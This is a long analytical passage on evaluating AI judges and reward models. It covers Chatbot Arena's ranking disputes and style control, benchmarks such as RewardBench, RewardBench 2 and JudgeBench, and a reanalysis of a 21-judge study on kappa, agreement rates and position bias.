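| A | 1,500 | 1,480 | 1,500 | 1,480 |
| B | 1,490 | 1,505 | 1,400 | 1,415 |
| C | 1,480 | 1,470 | 1,300 | 1,290 |
| D | 1,470 | 1,495 | 1,200 | 1,225 |
| E | 1,460 | 1,465 | 1,100 | 1,105 |

With unequal models, the judge reproduces the human ranking exactly, so tau and rho are both 1. With close models, it ranks them B, D, A, C, E, which gives a tau of 0.4 and a rho of 0.5.

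Adding a few weak models can hide the problem. Suppose we add five much weaker models to the close list, and the judge ranks them correctly at the bottom. Rho for the ten models rises to 0.94 and tau to 0.87, although the judge still makes the same mistakes among the five best. The higher figures don't help a developer who wants to know which of two strong models is better.

The 20 models behind Arena-Hard's rho of 0.94 differed widely in strength, with win rates against the baseline from 8.6% to 82.6%. Arena's current top ten are within 26 rating points of each other. A fresh set of human votes would probably reorder some of them, so even a perfect judge might not achieve a high correlation on that list.

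Gao, Liu and colleagues (2025) confirmed the effect in controlled experiments. Their paper, *Re-evaluating Automatic LLM System Ranking for Alignment with Human Preference*, splits an automatic test into four parts: the requests, the judge, the format of its verdicts and the method that combines them into a ranking. They varied each part and found that the combination of parts affects how well the ranking matches people's. The match fell sharply when the models were of similar strength. Judges that were more accurate on individual verdicts didn't always produce better rankings.

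Arena-Hard shows how much the choice of judge alone can matter. When LMSYS replaced GPT-4-Turbo with Claude 3 Opus and kept the same requests, agreement with Arena fell from 89.1% to 66.7% and rho from 0.94 to 0.77. Separability barely changed, at 83.7%, so the new judge still separated nearly as many pairs of models, but its order matched Arena's less often. Yi-34B, a model from an unrelated company, gained 23.5 points, more than the 11 to 17 points gained by the three Claude models, so self-preference alone doesn't explain the higher scores. LMSYS found that Claude tended to treat errors in code and mathematics leniently, which would help weaker models.

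### Preferences that go in circles

Ranking models by their win rate against one baseline works only if the judge's preferences are transitive, meaning that if it prefers A to B and B to C, it also prefers A to C. Xu and colleagues tested this on AlpacaEval's requests with four sets of three models. GPT-4-Turbo's preferences were circular on 4% to 8% of requests, most often when all three models were similar in strength. GPT-3.5-Turbo's were circular on 21% to 23%, which is close to the 25% that random choices would produce. On more than 96% of requests, at least one of GPT-3.5-Turbo's three preferences changed with the order of the answers.

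Position bias explains only part of the problem. GPT-4-Turbo still produced some circles on requests where the order of the answers affected none of its three preferences. Xu and colleagues suggest that the judge applies different criteria to different pairs. For example, A could beat B on accuracy, B could beat C on clarity, and C could beat A on completeness.

When Xu and colleagues averaged over all requests and both orders, the circles disappeared, but the win rates were still inconsistent. GPT-4-Turbo and GPT-4o were tied at 50%, so they should have done equally well against Claude 3 Opus, but GPT-4o beat it 68% of the time and GPT-4-Turbo 72%. Differences like this are enough to change a ranking. Using each of 20 models in turn as the baseline, they produced 20 rankings from the same judge and the same requests. Only 20% of the models had the same rank in all 20, and on average two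 rankings placed 61% of the models in the same position.

Their remedy is to compare every model with every other and fit Bradley–Terry scores to the results. With the length correction in place, this raised Kendall's tau with Arena from 0.82 to 0.86, reducing the number of reversed pairs from 17 to 13 out of 190. The gain is small, and it may not carry over to other lists of models, since only one was tested. A stronger argument for the method is that nobody has to choose a baseline. It requires more comparisons, however, because a new model has to face all the others. Xu and colleagues reduce the number by choosing opponents of similar strength, as in a Swiss-system chess tournament. This takes about five opponents for a list of 20 and works nearly as well.

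Letting the judge declare ties made circular preferences more common. Asking it to reason before answering did too, although it reduced position bias. Human votes may also be non-transitive, in which case Arena's ranking only approximates its voters' preferences.

### Disputes over Arena's fairness

So far, Arena's ranking has served as the ground truth for checking judges. In *The Leaderboard Illusion*, Singh, Nan and colleagues (2025) argued that the ranking favours a few large companies. Several of the researchers disclose that they work for Cohere, whose models compete on the site. Their main complaint is that companies could privately test unreleased models under code names, see the scores, and publish only the best one. Between January and March 2025, they identified 27 private variants from Meta, shortly before it released Llama 4, and ten from Google.

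Choosing the best of several scores can raise the published score in two ways, one of which is luck. If a company enters many equally good variants, sampling error will make some score too high, and the company can publish one of those. Singh and colleagues demonstrated this by entering two identical copies of a Cohere model, which scored 1,052 and 1,069, with four other models ranked between them. Arena replied that the confidence intervals, roughly 20 points either way, overlap. They do, but a company that can choose the higher of two noisy scores still benefits from the noise.

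The size of this benefit is disputed. In simulations, Singh and colleagues found a gain of about 100 points with ten variants and one of about 50 with twenty. Arena objected that such figures depend on how much variation the simulation assumes, and put the gain at about 11 points after 50 tests with 3,000 votes. A rough calculation supports Arena's figure if the gain comes from luck alone. The highest of 50 equally good entries scores on average about 2.25 standard errors above its true score. Models with about 3,000 votes now have intervals of ±10 or 11 points, so a standard error is a little over 5 points and the expected gain is about 12. New votes after the release gradually remove this gain.

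The other way is to choose among variants that differ. Singh and colleagues entered two versions of a larger Cohere model, both candidates for release, and they scored 1,059 and 1,097, with nine models in between. New votes don't remove this advantage, because Arena's visitors do prefer the chosen version. Arena considers this good, since the site helps companies find their best models. But "best" here means best liked by Arena's visitors, and a company with 27 attempts can fit its model to their tastes more closely than a company with one.

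Llama 4 is another example of such fitting. In April 2025, Meta's entry on the leaderboard was a different model from the one it had released publicly. Willison (2025) quotes Arena's statement that the entry was "a customized model to optimize for human preference" and that Meta should have made this clearer. Arena published more than 2,000 of the entry's comparisons and added the public version, Llama 4 Maverick, to the site. In November 2026, Maverick ranked 260th, behind a version of GPT-4o that is almost a year older.

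Arena's rules of April 2026 still allow companies to test several private variants. If a model's votes were cast before its release, Arena marks the score as preliminary until enough new votes come in. A company that wants a score published before release must confirm in writing that the released model will be identical to the one tested.

Singh and colleagues also found large differences in how often the site showed each company's models. A single model from Google or OpenAI took part in as many as 34% of a day's comparisons, while the maximum for the small company Reka was 3.3%. Arena answered that it shows the best models more often to give visitors a better experience. Reweighting can keep these differences from biasing the scores, but models with more comparisons still get narrower confidence intervals, and their developers receive more of the visitors' requests.

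Those requests are useful for training. When Singh and colleagues raised the share of Arena data in a small model's training from 0% to 70%, its win rate on Arena-Hard rose from 23.5% to 49.9%. Its score on MMLU, a multiple-choice test of knowledge, fell slightly. Arena objected that the result is weak evidence about Arena itself, because Arena-Hard uses an AI judge and no human labels. Singh and colleagues had relied on the shortcut described above, which Arena's founders had promoted with the 89.1% agreement figure. But even if two rankings of existing models match closely, a change in training may not move a model equally far in both.

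Old models pose another problem for anyone who uses Arena as a reference. Singh and colleagues found that the site had almost stopped showing 205 of 243 public models, although its code listed only 47 as retired. Arena now keeps a public list of retired models. A retired model's score comes from the requests users made while it was still being shown, and those requests have changed. The share in languages other than English rose from 23.9% in April 2023 to 43.5% in January 2025. A retired model that is good at Russian can't benefit from this rise, and reweighting old votes can't supply the missing comparisons.

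For someone checking a judge, these disputes matter most at the top of the list. An advantage of 10 points doesn't change the order of models that are 200 points apart, but it can move a model several places within the current top ten. A judge that ranks that model correctly would then appear wrong.

### Style control and the people who vote

Arena's voters, like AI judges, may respond to the look of an answer as well as its content. In August 2024, LMSYS (2024) introduced style control, which adds four features to the Bradley–Terry calculation: the length of the answer and the numbers of headers, bold passages and lists. In simplified form:

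log-odds that A beats B = difference in strength + effect of the differences in style

The calculation estimates both parts from the votes, and the ranking uses only the first. This method works much like AlpacaEval's length correction and has the same weakness, because a list can make an answer easier to use and a longer answer can be more complete. It also doesn't correct for other aspects of style, such as flattery or a friendly tone.

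Arena also publishes a ranking without style control, so anyone claiming that a judge matches Arena should specify which ranking they used. The uncorrected ranking is closer to what visitors chose, and a judge may match it better because it favors long answers. The corrected ranking estimates what visitors would have chosen if all answers had been alike in style.

The votes come from visitors to the site, who are not selected to represent a wider population. Arena's FAQ mentions enthusiasts, students, researchers, developers and everyday users, while Singh and colleagues describe the audience as leaning towards developers. They mention a set of 33,000 Arena conversations with dozens of questions about *Star Trek* and none about Chaucer. About 20% of the requests that reached Cohere's models between November 2024 and April 2025 were duplicates or near-duplicates. Arena also publishes separate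 rankings for fields such as law and medicine, and for expert-level requests, which made up only 5.5% of the total when LMArena's *Leaderboard Changelog* introduced the category in 2025. A judge could match the overall ranking well but predict the preferences of lawyers or doctors poorly.

Visitors vote on answers to their own questions, so they know what they wanted to find out, but they often can't tell whether an answer is correct. Normally only one person votes on each pair of answers, so Arena's votes provide no human baseline for individual verdicts, unlike the MT-Bench comparisons with repeated votes.

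## RewardBench and JudgeBench: published rankings of judges

Chatbot Arena ranks the models that write answers, while other public lists rank the judges. The organisers of these lists give every judge the same requests and answers, and decide in advance which answer is better. A judge's score is the share of items on which it picks that answer, so a high position shows close agreement with the organisers' labels. Whether it also shows close agreement with human preferences depends on where the labels come from. In the best-known lists, most labels record which answer is correct or follows a rule.

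### RewardBench

*RewardBench* (Lambert, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2024) was the first widely used list of this kind, mainly for reward models. Its core has 2,985 requests with two answers each. The Chat section pairs a strong model's answer with a much weaker model's, or an answer that GPT-4 scored highly on MT-Bench with one that it scored low. Chat Hard consists mostly of trick pairs, in which the worse answer is well written but responds to a slightly different request. In the Safety section, one answer refuses and the other complies. In the Reasoning section, the better answer is working code or a reference solution to a mathematics problem, and the worse one contains an error.

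The team checked pairs by hand and removed those with doubtful labels, but some of the remaining labels are debatable. In one item in the Chat section, the task is to count how often the words "Amazon", "river" and "you" appear in a paragraph about the Amazon and sort them by frequency. The preferred answer gives 2, 2 and 1, and the other gives 1, 2 and 1. "Amazon" appears seven times, so both are wrong, although the preferred answer is slightly closer and correctly sorted.

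A reward model wins an item if it gives the preferred answer the higher score, so guessing yields 50%. The total is a weighted average of five sections. The fifth, Prior Sets, has about 17,000 pairs from older datasets, mostly labelled by people. Lambert and colleagues gave it half the weight of the others because they considered it noisy and its tasks poorly defined. Human preferences therefore make up only about a ninth of the total (0.5 out of 4.5). StableLM 2 12B Chat, eighth in their published table, scored 77.4 overall but 48.4 on Prior Sets, which is no better than guessing.

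### RewardBench 2

*RewardBench 2* (Malik, Pyatkin and colleagues, 2025) is a harder version of the test. Most items now have one right answer and three wrong ones, so random guessing scores 25% on them. About 70% of the requests are real users' messages that had not appeared in earlier tests. Models score about 20 points lower than on the original. The 1,865 items fall into six domains, each with its own way of deciding which answer is right.

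| Domain | Items | How the team chose the right answer |
|---|---|---|
| Factuality | 475 | GPT-4o and Claude 3.7 Sonnet agree that it is the accurate one |
| Precise instructions | 160 | A program confirms that it obeys a rule, such as avoiding the letter "u" |
| Mathematics | 183 | It matches the majority of sampled solutions, and a person has checked it |
| Safety | 450 | It declines a request that written criteria class as one to decline; GPT-4o applied the criteria and people checked the result |
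| Focus | 495 | It answers the actual request, while the others answer altered versions |
| Ties | 102 | It is one of several correct answers, checked by hand |

In one mathematics item, a user asks what kind of triangle has angles of 27°, 73° and 80°. The right answer is an acute scalene triangle, and the three wrong answers call it obtuse. A person who knows some geometry would prefer the right answer, so correctness and preference coincide. They may differ in a safety item where a user asks how to build a homemade tattoo gun. The right answer is a refusal, but the user would probably prefer one of the three wrong answers, which give instructions.

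The Ties domain covers questions with several correct answers, such as "Name a color of the rainbow". A reward model should score every correct colour above every wrong answer, and the gap between correct and wrong answers should be larger than the gap between the highest-scored and lowest-scored correct colours. The total score weights the six domains equally, whatever their size, so an item on precise instructions counts about three times as much as one on focus.

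### JudgeBench

JudgeBench tests prompted judges on 350 pairs of answers to questions on knowledge, reasoning, mathematics and coding. To build it, Tan, Zhuang and colleagues (*JudgeBench*, 2024) took difficult questions with known answers from existing tests and had GPT-4o answer each one several times. They kept the questions that GPT-4o got right only some of the time, and paired a right answer to each with a wrong one. Since the same model wrote both answers, they have a similar style and almost the same average length, so a judge gains little by favouring long answers.

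A typical knowledge question gives ten options and asks which muscle is most active when the jaw moves to the right. The correct option is the left lateral pterygoid. In a pair built from such a question, one answer picks this muscle and the other picks a different one. A program compares each answer with the known solution, and a second model, GPT-4o-mini, also checks it. Tan and colleagues discarded answers on which the two checks disagreed. In one such case, GPT-4o named the right muscle but wrote its final choice as "IIIIi" instead of "IIIII".

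On JudgeBench, judges see each pair in both orders. They score a point if they pick the right answer both times, or once with a tie the other time. Picking a different answer when the order changes counts as an error. A judge that picked at random each time would therefore score only 25%, and one that always chose the first answer would score zero. Mistral 7B chose the first answer in 624 of 700 comparisons and scored 7.4%. Tan and colleagues nevertheless compare the results with a guessing rate of 50%, and describe GPT-4o's 50.9% with a simple prompt as no better than chance. That rate is correct for reward models, whose choices can't change with the order. The scoring therefore makes prompted judges look weaker next to reward models than they would if both orders were averaged.

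The ranking also depends on which model wrote the answers being judged. On the original answers, written by GPT-4o, Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored 64.3% as a judge and GPT-4o scored 56.6%. When Tan and colleagues rebuilt the test with answers by Claude 3.5 Sonnet, Claude's score fell to 44.8% and GPT-4o led with 53.9%.

### Preference Proxy Evaluations

*How to Evaluate Reward Models for RLHF* (Frick, Li and colleagues, 2024) introduced Preference Proxy Evaluations, a test that measures preference and correctness separately. (RLHF, reinforcement learning from human feedback, trains a language model with a reward model that has learned from people's choices.) The preference part contains 16,038 votes by 6,120 Chatbot Arena visitors on answers from 20 models. The main score is the agreement rate on votes that weren't ties, so it directly measures how closely a judge matches those visitors' preferences.

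The correctness part has 2,555 requests from tests with checkable answers. For each request, one model wrote 32 answers. One measure is how often the reward model scores a correct answer higher than an incorrect one. Another is how good the answer it scores highest is as the number of candidates grows from 1 to 32. With more candidates, a correct answer is more likely to be among them, but so is a bad answer that the reward model scores too highly.

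| Test | Labels from human preference | Other labels |
|---|---|---|
| RewardBench | Prior Sets, about a ninth of the score | Working code, reference solutions, required refusals, and GPT-4 scores or model strength with a manual check |
| RewardBench 2 | None | Correctness, obedience to instructions, required refusals |
| JudgeBench | None | Correctness |
| Preference Proxy Evaluations | 16,038 Arena votes | Correctness on 2,555 requests |

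Agreement with votes is much lower than the scores on the older tests. The best single judge, GPT-4o with Arena-Hard's prompt, matched 67.7% of votes, and a rule that favours longer answers matched 59.8%. With only one vote per pair, the highest achievable agreement is unknown, so the 67.7% doesn't show that GPT-4o is a poor judge.

### How close together the top scores are

The top five scores in Malik and colleagues' table are 84.1, 82.1, 80.5, 80.0 and 79.5. Skywork-Reward-V2-Llama-3.1-8B, a reward model with only 8 billion parameters, is first, and Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro is fifth. Given the number of items in each domain, sampling error makes the leader's score uncertain by about 2 points either way. The models in places eight to fifteen score between 76.7 and 75.3, so their order means very little. Which model comes first also depends on weighting the domains equally, because Gemini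 2.5 Pro scores 12 points higher than the Skywork model in mathematics and 18 points lower on focus.

On JudgeBench, OpenAI's o3-mini leads Tan and colleagues' table with 80.9% at its highest reasoning setting and 76.6% at medium, a gap of 15 pairs. Next are o1-preview with 75.4% and DeepSeek-R1 with 73.1%. At its highest setting, o3-mini got all 42 coding pairs right, so that category can't distinguish it from a better judge. Both tables stop at models from 2025 and omit today's strongest.

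### Testing a ranking by picking the best of sixteen answers

A ranking of judges is more useful if the higher-ranked judges also perform better in use. *Rethinking Reward Model Evaluation* (2024) pointed out that developers commonly measure accuracy on a fixed set of pairs, though it is not yet known whether that accuracy predicts performance in use.

Malik and colleagues tested how well 113 reward models choose among answers. A small language model, Tulu 3 8B SFT, wrote 16 answers to each request in seven existing tests of mathematics, coding, knowledge and other skills. Each reward model picked the answer it rated highest, and the team scored the picks as if they were Tulu's only answers. The reward models' average results across the seven tests had a correlation of 0.87 with their RewardBench 2 scores. Scores in the benchmark's focus and ties domains predicted the results less well than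 scores in factuality.

The correlation is good evidence that RewardBench 2 identifies reward models that can find correct answers. It is much weaker evidence about human preferences, because every test except AlpacaEval has right answers, and an AI judge scores AlpacaEval. Malik and colleagues also deliberately used a weak model to write the answers, because stronger models got so many of their 16 answers right that choosing among them mattered less and the results were less informative. The correlation may therefore not hold when a reward model chooses among a current model's answers to hard questions.

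### Testing a ranking by training models

The other common use of a reward model is in training, where a language model learns to write answers that score highly. Malik and colleagues tried this with 17 reward models, using proximal policy optimization (PPO). In PPO, the language model writes answers, the reward model scores them, and small adjustments to the language model make high-scoring answers more likely. Each run started from Tulu 3 8B SFT, which averaged 54.1 on nine tests before this training.

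| Reward models | Number | RewardBench 2 score | Trained model's average |
|---|---|---|---|
| Built on Tulu, with matching training requests | 9 | 49.8 to 68.7 | 59.5 to 60.7 |
| Built on Tulu, deliberately bad | 3 | 6.1 to 42.0 | 38.0 to 56.4 |
| Built on Tulu, with different training requests | 2 | 65.6 to 66.7 | 57.0 to 58.5 |
| Built on Llama 3.1 8B Instruct | 3 | 69.4 to 72.9 | 54.5 to 56.4 |

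The reward model with the highest score, 72.9, improved the language model by only 0.4 points, while one with a score of 49.8 improved it by 6.1. Yet the top-scoring model was the best of all 17 at picking among 16 answers. Malik and colleagues conclude that a reward model for this kind of training should come from the same model family as the language model being trained. They recommend copying the recipe of a top-ranked reward model rather than using the model itself.

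Calculated from the published figures, the correlation between RewardBench 2 scores and training results is about 0.72 across all 17 reward models, but about −0.72 without the three deliberately bad ones. The positive correlation is mostly due to the obvious failure of those three, and the negative one is mostly due to the mismatch between Llama-based reward models and Tulu. Among the nine well-matched reward models, the ranking is almost unrelated to the training result.

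*When Errors Can Be Beneficial* (2026) gives a more general reason why accuracy can be a poor guide to training. Accuracy counts every disagreement with the true preference as harmful, but errors differ in how they affect training. For someone who only wants a judge to compare finished answers, the test with 16 answers is more relevant than the training experiment.

Of the studies covered here, only Frick and colleagues had people judge the trained models. They took nine reward models with high RewardBench scores and had each one rate 16 answers to each of 8,000 requests. Llama 3.1 8B Instruct wrote all the answers. For each request, the reward model's highest-rated answer became the good example and a randomly drawn answer the bad one. They then trained a separate copy of Llama on each reward model's pairs with direct preference optimization, which learns from such pairs without using a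 reward model during training. In September 2024, Arena's visitors compared the nine trained models and three unmodified models in 12,190 blind votes.

The trained models scored between 1,172 and 1,216, compared with 1,178 for the original Llama. Intervals were about 10 points either way, so training with four of the nine reward models had no clear effect. The best model would beat the worst in about 56% of votes.

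Agreement with human votes predicted these results best. Frick and colleagues report a correlation of 0.77, rising to 0.80 when they focused on each reward model's weakest categories. RewardBench scores correlated negatively with the results, but all nine reward models had been chosen for their high scores, and such a narrow range makes a correlation hard to detect. Measures of how similarly a reward model and the voters ranked the 20 chatbots had almost no correlation with the results. Training uses verdicts on single answers, so it makes sense that agreement at the verdict level predicted the results better than agreement at the system level.

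The 0.77 should be treated with caution because it is based on only nine models, so the true correlation could plausibly be anywhere from about 0.2 to 0.95, and because Frick and colleagues chose this measure after comparing dozens on the same nine models. If overall agreement with the votes is used instead, the correlation calculated from their tables is about 0.71. That figure depends mostly on the two best reward models, both called Athene, which Frick, Li and two of their co-authors had helped to develop. Without those two models, the correlation is about 0.3.

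### A published position as a stand-in for fidelity

A developer who needs a judge could look up a published ranking instead of collecting human votes. If the judge is already listed, no new testing is needed. If it isn't, running RewardBench 2 takes about 8 minutes for a typical reward model with 8 billion parameters. All judges are tested on the same items, and anyone can repeat the test. But scores are comparable only if everyone uses the same version. *Beyond Rubrics* (2026), for example, leaves out the Ties domain and sets aside 100 items from each of the other domains, so its scores can't be compared with those in Malik and colleagues' table.

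Some direct evidence supports using the stand-in. Malik and colleagues also ran their 17 reward models on Frick and colleagues' human votes, and the results correlated at 0.89 with RewardBench 2 scores. But without the three deliberately bad models, the published figures give a correlation of only about 0.46. The remaining 14 range from 49.8 to 72.6 on RewardBench 2 but only from 59.5% to 63.5% on human votes. A published score can therefore identify a broken judge, but it is a poor guide to which of two working judges agrees more with people.

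The rankings probably differ mainly because the labels do. A judge that prefers a correct but clumsy answer gains on JudgeBench and may lose on Arena votes. Skywork-Reward-Gemma-2-27B had the highest score of the five reward models on JudgeBench, 64.3%, but came last of 29 judges on Frick and colleagues' human votes, where its 56.6% was lower than the score from favouring the longer answer. Judges' rankings often change between benchmarks even when the labels are similar.

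Once the top scores approach 100%, a ranking is less useful for comparing the best judges. Tan and colleagues report accuracy of up to 97% on RewardBench's reasoning pairs. They suspect that developers had trained on these pairs, since the mathematics pairs come from a dataset widely used to train reward models. Malik and colleagues found that scores on the two versions of RewardBench matched less well for other developers' models than for models they had trained themselves, which suggests that some developers had fitted their models to the first version.

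A subtler problem arises when the same model helps label both the training data and the test. One of the two training sets that Malik and colleagues used contains 270,000 verdicts by GPT-4o, which also helped determine every factuality label in the test. Reward models trained on that set scored 8 to 13 points higher on factuality than otherwise similar models trained on the other set. They may have become better at spotting errors or learned to reproduce GPT-4o's judgments of what counts as an error.

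The task may also differ. RewardBench 2 mixes answers from many models, while a company comparing two versions of its own chatbot has answers from only one model family. Malik and colleagues found that reward models slightly favour answers from the model they were built on, so a judge related to the chatbot could rate the chatbot's answers differently from those in the benchmark.

A small direct check avoids most of these problems. *PLawBench* (2026), a test of legal work, had three legal experts grade answers to at least 10% of the questions in each area of law. It compared their grades with scores from Gemini 3.0 Pro Preview, GPT-5.1 and Qwen3-Max, and chose Gemini because its scores matched the experts' grades best. This took expert time, but it measured agreement with legal experts on the legal work being tested. A published ranking would still have helped to choose which judges to compare.

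### Choosing the strongest model as the judge

Some developers skip rankings of judges too and use the most capable model they can afford. This relies on a separate assumption, that a more capable model is a better judge, which can fail because a model can be good at solving problems without sharing people's preferences.

Results from JudgeBench support the assumption for correctness. Tan and colleagues had four models both solve the benchmark's questions and judge answers to them, and the models ranked in the same order on both tasks. GPT-4o solved 54.6% and judged 56.6% correctly, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 64% on both. The two scores differed more within categories. Claude solved 88% of the coding questions but picked the right program in only 64% of the pairs, while all four models judged mathematics answers more accurately than they solved the problems.

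A judge model's ability matters less for matching human votes. In Frick and colleagues' data, with Arena-Hard's prompt, GPT-4o matched 67.7% of votes and the much smaller GPT-4o-mini matched 66.5%. Switching to AlpacaEval's prompt lowered GPT-4o-mini to 62.8%, so the prompt made a bigger difference than the model. Among reward models, Athene-RM-8B matched 64.6% of votes, while Nemotron-4-340B-Reward, which has about forty times as many parameters, matched 59.3%.

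## Twenty-one judges on three benchmarks: does a judge's rank carry over?

A published ranking can replace a direct measurement only if judges keep roughly the same order from one test to the next. Norman and colleagues checked this in March and April 2026 by running 21 judges from nine providers on the same three benchmarks, collecting about 541,000 verdicts. MT-Bench supplied 2,391 comparisons with human votes, and JudgeBench supplied its 350 pairs, each with one right and one wrong answer. RewardBench supplied 2,981 pairs, which excluded its Prior Sets section of older human-labelled datasets.

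The judges ranged from Qwen 3 8B, a small open model, to Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6. All ran at temperature 0, which makes a model pick its most probable next word rather than sampling one at random.

Norman and colleagues also switched off or limited the reasoning that newer models write before answering, partly because long reasoning can use up the output limit before the model gives a verdict. GPT-5.4, DeepSeek V3.2, Kimi K2.5 and GLM-5 ran without reasoning, and the two Gemini Pro models had a budget of 128 tokens, or roughly 100 words, so the results don't show how these models judge at their normal settings. The configuration table lists no such restriction for Minimax M2.7 or GPT-oss 120B. Both rank much higher on JudgeBench, where reasoning helps, than on MT-Bench, and their settings may explain some of the difference.

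### How far the three rankings agree

| Benchmark | What the labels mostly record | Range of kappa | Spread in points | Sampling error of a typical kappa |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| MT-Bench | Human votes | 0.376 to 0.511 | 13.5 | about ±3 |
| JudgeBench | Correctness | 0.271 to 0.875 | 60.4 | about ±8 |
| RewardBench | Correctness and required refusals | 0.616 to 0.898 | 28.1 | about ±2 |

Norman and colleagues publish no confidence intervals, so the last column is a rough calculation from the number of items. They conclude that JudgeBench separates judges 4.5 times as sharply as MT-Bench because its spread is 4.5 times as large. But JudgeBench has far fewer items, so relative to sampling error its spread is less than twice that of MT-Bench. By that measure, RewardBench separates the judges best. Neighbouring judges are on average 0.7 points apart on MT-Bench and 3 points apart on JudgeBench,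 and both gaps are too small to establish which judge is better.

These are the ranks by kappa of some of the judges:

| Judge | MT-Bench | JudgeBench | RewardBench |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 1 | 2 | 1 |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 2 | 1 | 4 |
| DeepSeek V3.2 | 3 | 13 | 12 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 5 | 20 | 17 |
| GPT-4o | 8 | 18 | 18 |
| Claude Sonnet 4 | 13 | 8 | 2 |
| Minimax M2.7 | 17 | 5 | 10 |

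Eleven of the 21 judges move at least four places between benchmarks, and Llama 3.3 70B moves furthest. The paper's abstract gives the largest shift as 14 places, but the published kappas put Llama 5th on MT-Bench and 20th on JudgeBench, a shift of 15. Norman and colleagues name Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6 as the only judges in the top three on every benchmark, but their table puts Opus fourth on RewardBench, with a kappa only 0.001 below third place.

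Spearman's rho, calculated from the published ranks, is 0.89 between JudgeBench and RewardBench, but only about 0.5 between MT-Bench and either of them. A judge's rank therefore carries over well between the two benchmarks that mostly reward correctness, but much less well to MT-Bench, which records human votes. Some of this mismatch is noise, because the judges' MT-Bench scores are so close together.

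Successive OpenAI models show the same split. GPT-4o, GPT-4.1 and GPT-5.4, released over nearly two years, have kappas of 0.309, 0.487 and 0.606 on JudgeBench, but 0.451, 0.451 and 0.457 on MT-Bench. The newer models are much better at picking the correct answer but hardly better at predicting the votes. They may be close to the highest agreement that such divided votes allow.

### Why agreement and kappa differ by 34 points or more

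The paper's most prominent claim is that agreement rates overstate a judge's skill by 33.8 to 41.3 points on MT-Bench, a gap that Norman and colleagues call "kappa deflation". Gemini 3.1 Pro, for example, has an agreement rate of 84.9% and a kappa of 0.511. However, correcting for chance can't produce such a large gap here. With p for the agreement rate and c for the agreement expected by chance, the formula for kappa gives

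p − κ = c × (1 − p) / (1 − c)

Norman and colleagues put c at about one third, which is right for three equally common verdicts. The gap is then half the disagreement rate of 15.1 points, or about 7.5 points. With two equally common verdicts, c is 0.5 and the gap equals the whole disagreement rate. A gap of 33.8 points would require c to be about 0.69, far too high for MT-Bench's fairly balanced labels.

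The agreement rate and kappa appear to cover different comparisons. The paper's appendix lists MT-Bench's verdicts as A, B and tie. It defines the agreement rate as excluding ties but mentions no such exclusion for kappa.

Suppose, for example, that people declare a tie on 20% of pairs, and a judge that never declares one matches 84.9% of their other votes. Its agreement rate over all pairs is 0.8 × 84.9%, or 67.9%. Chance agreement is 40%, so kappa is (0.679 − 0.4) / 0.6, or 0.465. That is about 38 points below 84.9%, close to the average gap in the paper. Leaving out ties accounts for 17 of those points, and the correction for chance accounts for the other 21. The same assumptions give kappas within 0.05 of the published ones for all 21 judges, and within 0.02 for 18 of them.

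The original MT-Bench results also fit this explanation. Zheng and colleagues reported that GPT-4 agreed with humans 66% of the time with ties included and 85% without them. If chance agreement is one third with ties and one half without, those rates correspond to kappas of 0.49 and 0.70. Norman and colleagues' statement that "85% agreement" means a kappa of about 0.48 therefore combines the agreement rate without ties with the kappa for a harder task, in which the judge must also predict ties. They recommend publishing both agreement and kappa, but readers can compare the two only if they cover the same items.

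On RewardBench, chance agreement is about 0.5 because the labels contain no ties and Norman and colleagues randomised the order of the answers. The gap between the agreement rate and kappa should therefore equal the error rate. It nearly does for Claude Sonnet 4, which is wrong on 5.6% of pairs and has a gap of 5.8 points. Averaged over all judges, the error rate is 8.8% and the gap is 10.2 points. The small excess could arise if the agreement rate leaves out a few pairs on which a judge declared a tie or gave no verdict, while kappa counts them. Balanced labels keep chance agreement low, but Norman and colleagues believe they raise it and attribute the larger gap on MT-Bench to its balanced labels.

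The choice of measure also affects the rankings. Claude Sonnet 4 is sixth on MT-Bench by agreement without ties but 13th by kappa. On JudgeBench, Gemini 3.1 Pro leads by agreement and Claude Opus 4.6 by kappa. Ranking the MT-Bench judges by agreement without ties raises rho with JudgeBench from 0.50 to 0.66, and with RewardBench from 0.51 to 0.69. Some of the apparent change in judges' ranks between benchmarks therefore comes from how they handle ties.

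Uneven labels can also make kappa far too low. RewardBench's standard loading program for prompted judges puts the preferred answer first in every pair. Unless the order is randomised, the correct label is always "first" and every judge gets a kappa of 0, however good it is. For a similar reason, *Debiasing as a Measurement Intervention* (2026) omits kappa for its human validation sets, whose labels are deliberately very uneven.

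### Position bias in a consistent judge

Test–retest reliability measures how consistently a judge gives the same verdict when a comparison is repeated. Norman and colleagues ran each comparison three to five times and calculated Krippendorff's alpha across the runs. Qwen 3 8B scored 0.992 on MT-Bench, the highest of the 17 judges in this test.

It also had the largest position bias, 0.192. Norman and colleagues measured this by showing the judge every pair in both orders and counting how often the first answer won. An unbiased judge would pick the first answer half the time, because every answer appears once in each position. Position bias is the distance from 50%, so the first answer won either about 69% or about 31% of the time.

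Swapping the answers changed Qwen's verdict on 18.9% of MT-Bench pairs and 36.7% of JudgeBench pairs. The MT-Bench figure doesn't fit well with the published bias of 0.192. If there are no ties, a judge that changes its verdict on 18.9% of pairs can have a bias of at most half that, or 0.095. Ties may have inflated the published bias, since a tie counts as no win for the first answer. Even so, the changed verdicts show that Qwen depends on the order of the answers much more than most of the other judges.

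Repeating a comparison in the same order can't reveal this problem, because the judge makes the same mistake each time. The combination of high reliability and high bias, which Norman and colleagues call a paradox, is to be expected, since a judge that always picked the first answer would repeat its verdicts perfectly. But a consistent judge isn't necessarily biased. Claude Opus 4.6 has a reliability of 0.958 and a position bias of only 0.004.

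The order of the answers matters more on hard questions. On average, swapping the answers changed 9.9% of verdicts on MT-Bench and 17.3% on JudgeBench. For Llama 3.3 70B the share rose from 7.7% to 25.3%, which fits its steep fall in the JudgeBench ranking. A judge that can't tell which answer is correct may choose by position. Gemini 3.1 Pro and Claude Opus 4.6, the two best judges on JudgeBench, changed only about 2% of their verdicts there, a smaller share than on MT-Bench.

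A verdict may also change after a swap simply because the judge is inconsistent. In *Cheap, Consistent, Calibrated, but Biased?*, Lukassen, Weisser and Silbersdorff (2026) therefore take the share of verdicts that change after a swap and subtract the share that change when the judge sees the original prompt again. If 12% change after a swap and 4% after a repeat, they attribute 8 percentage points to position.

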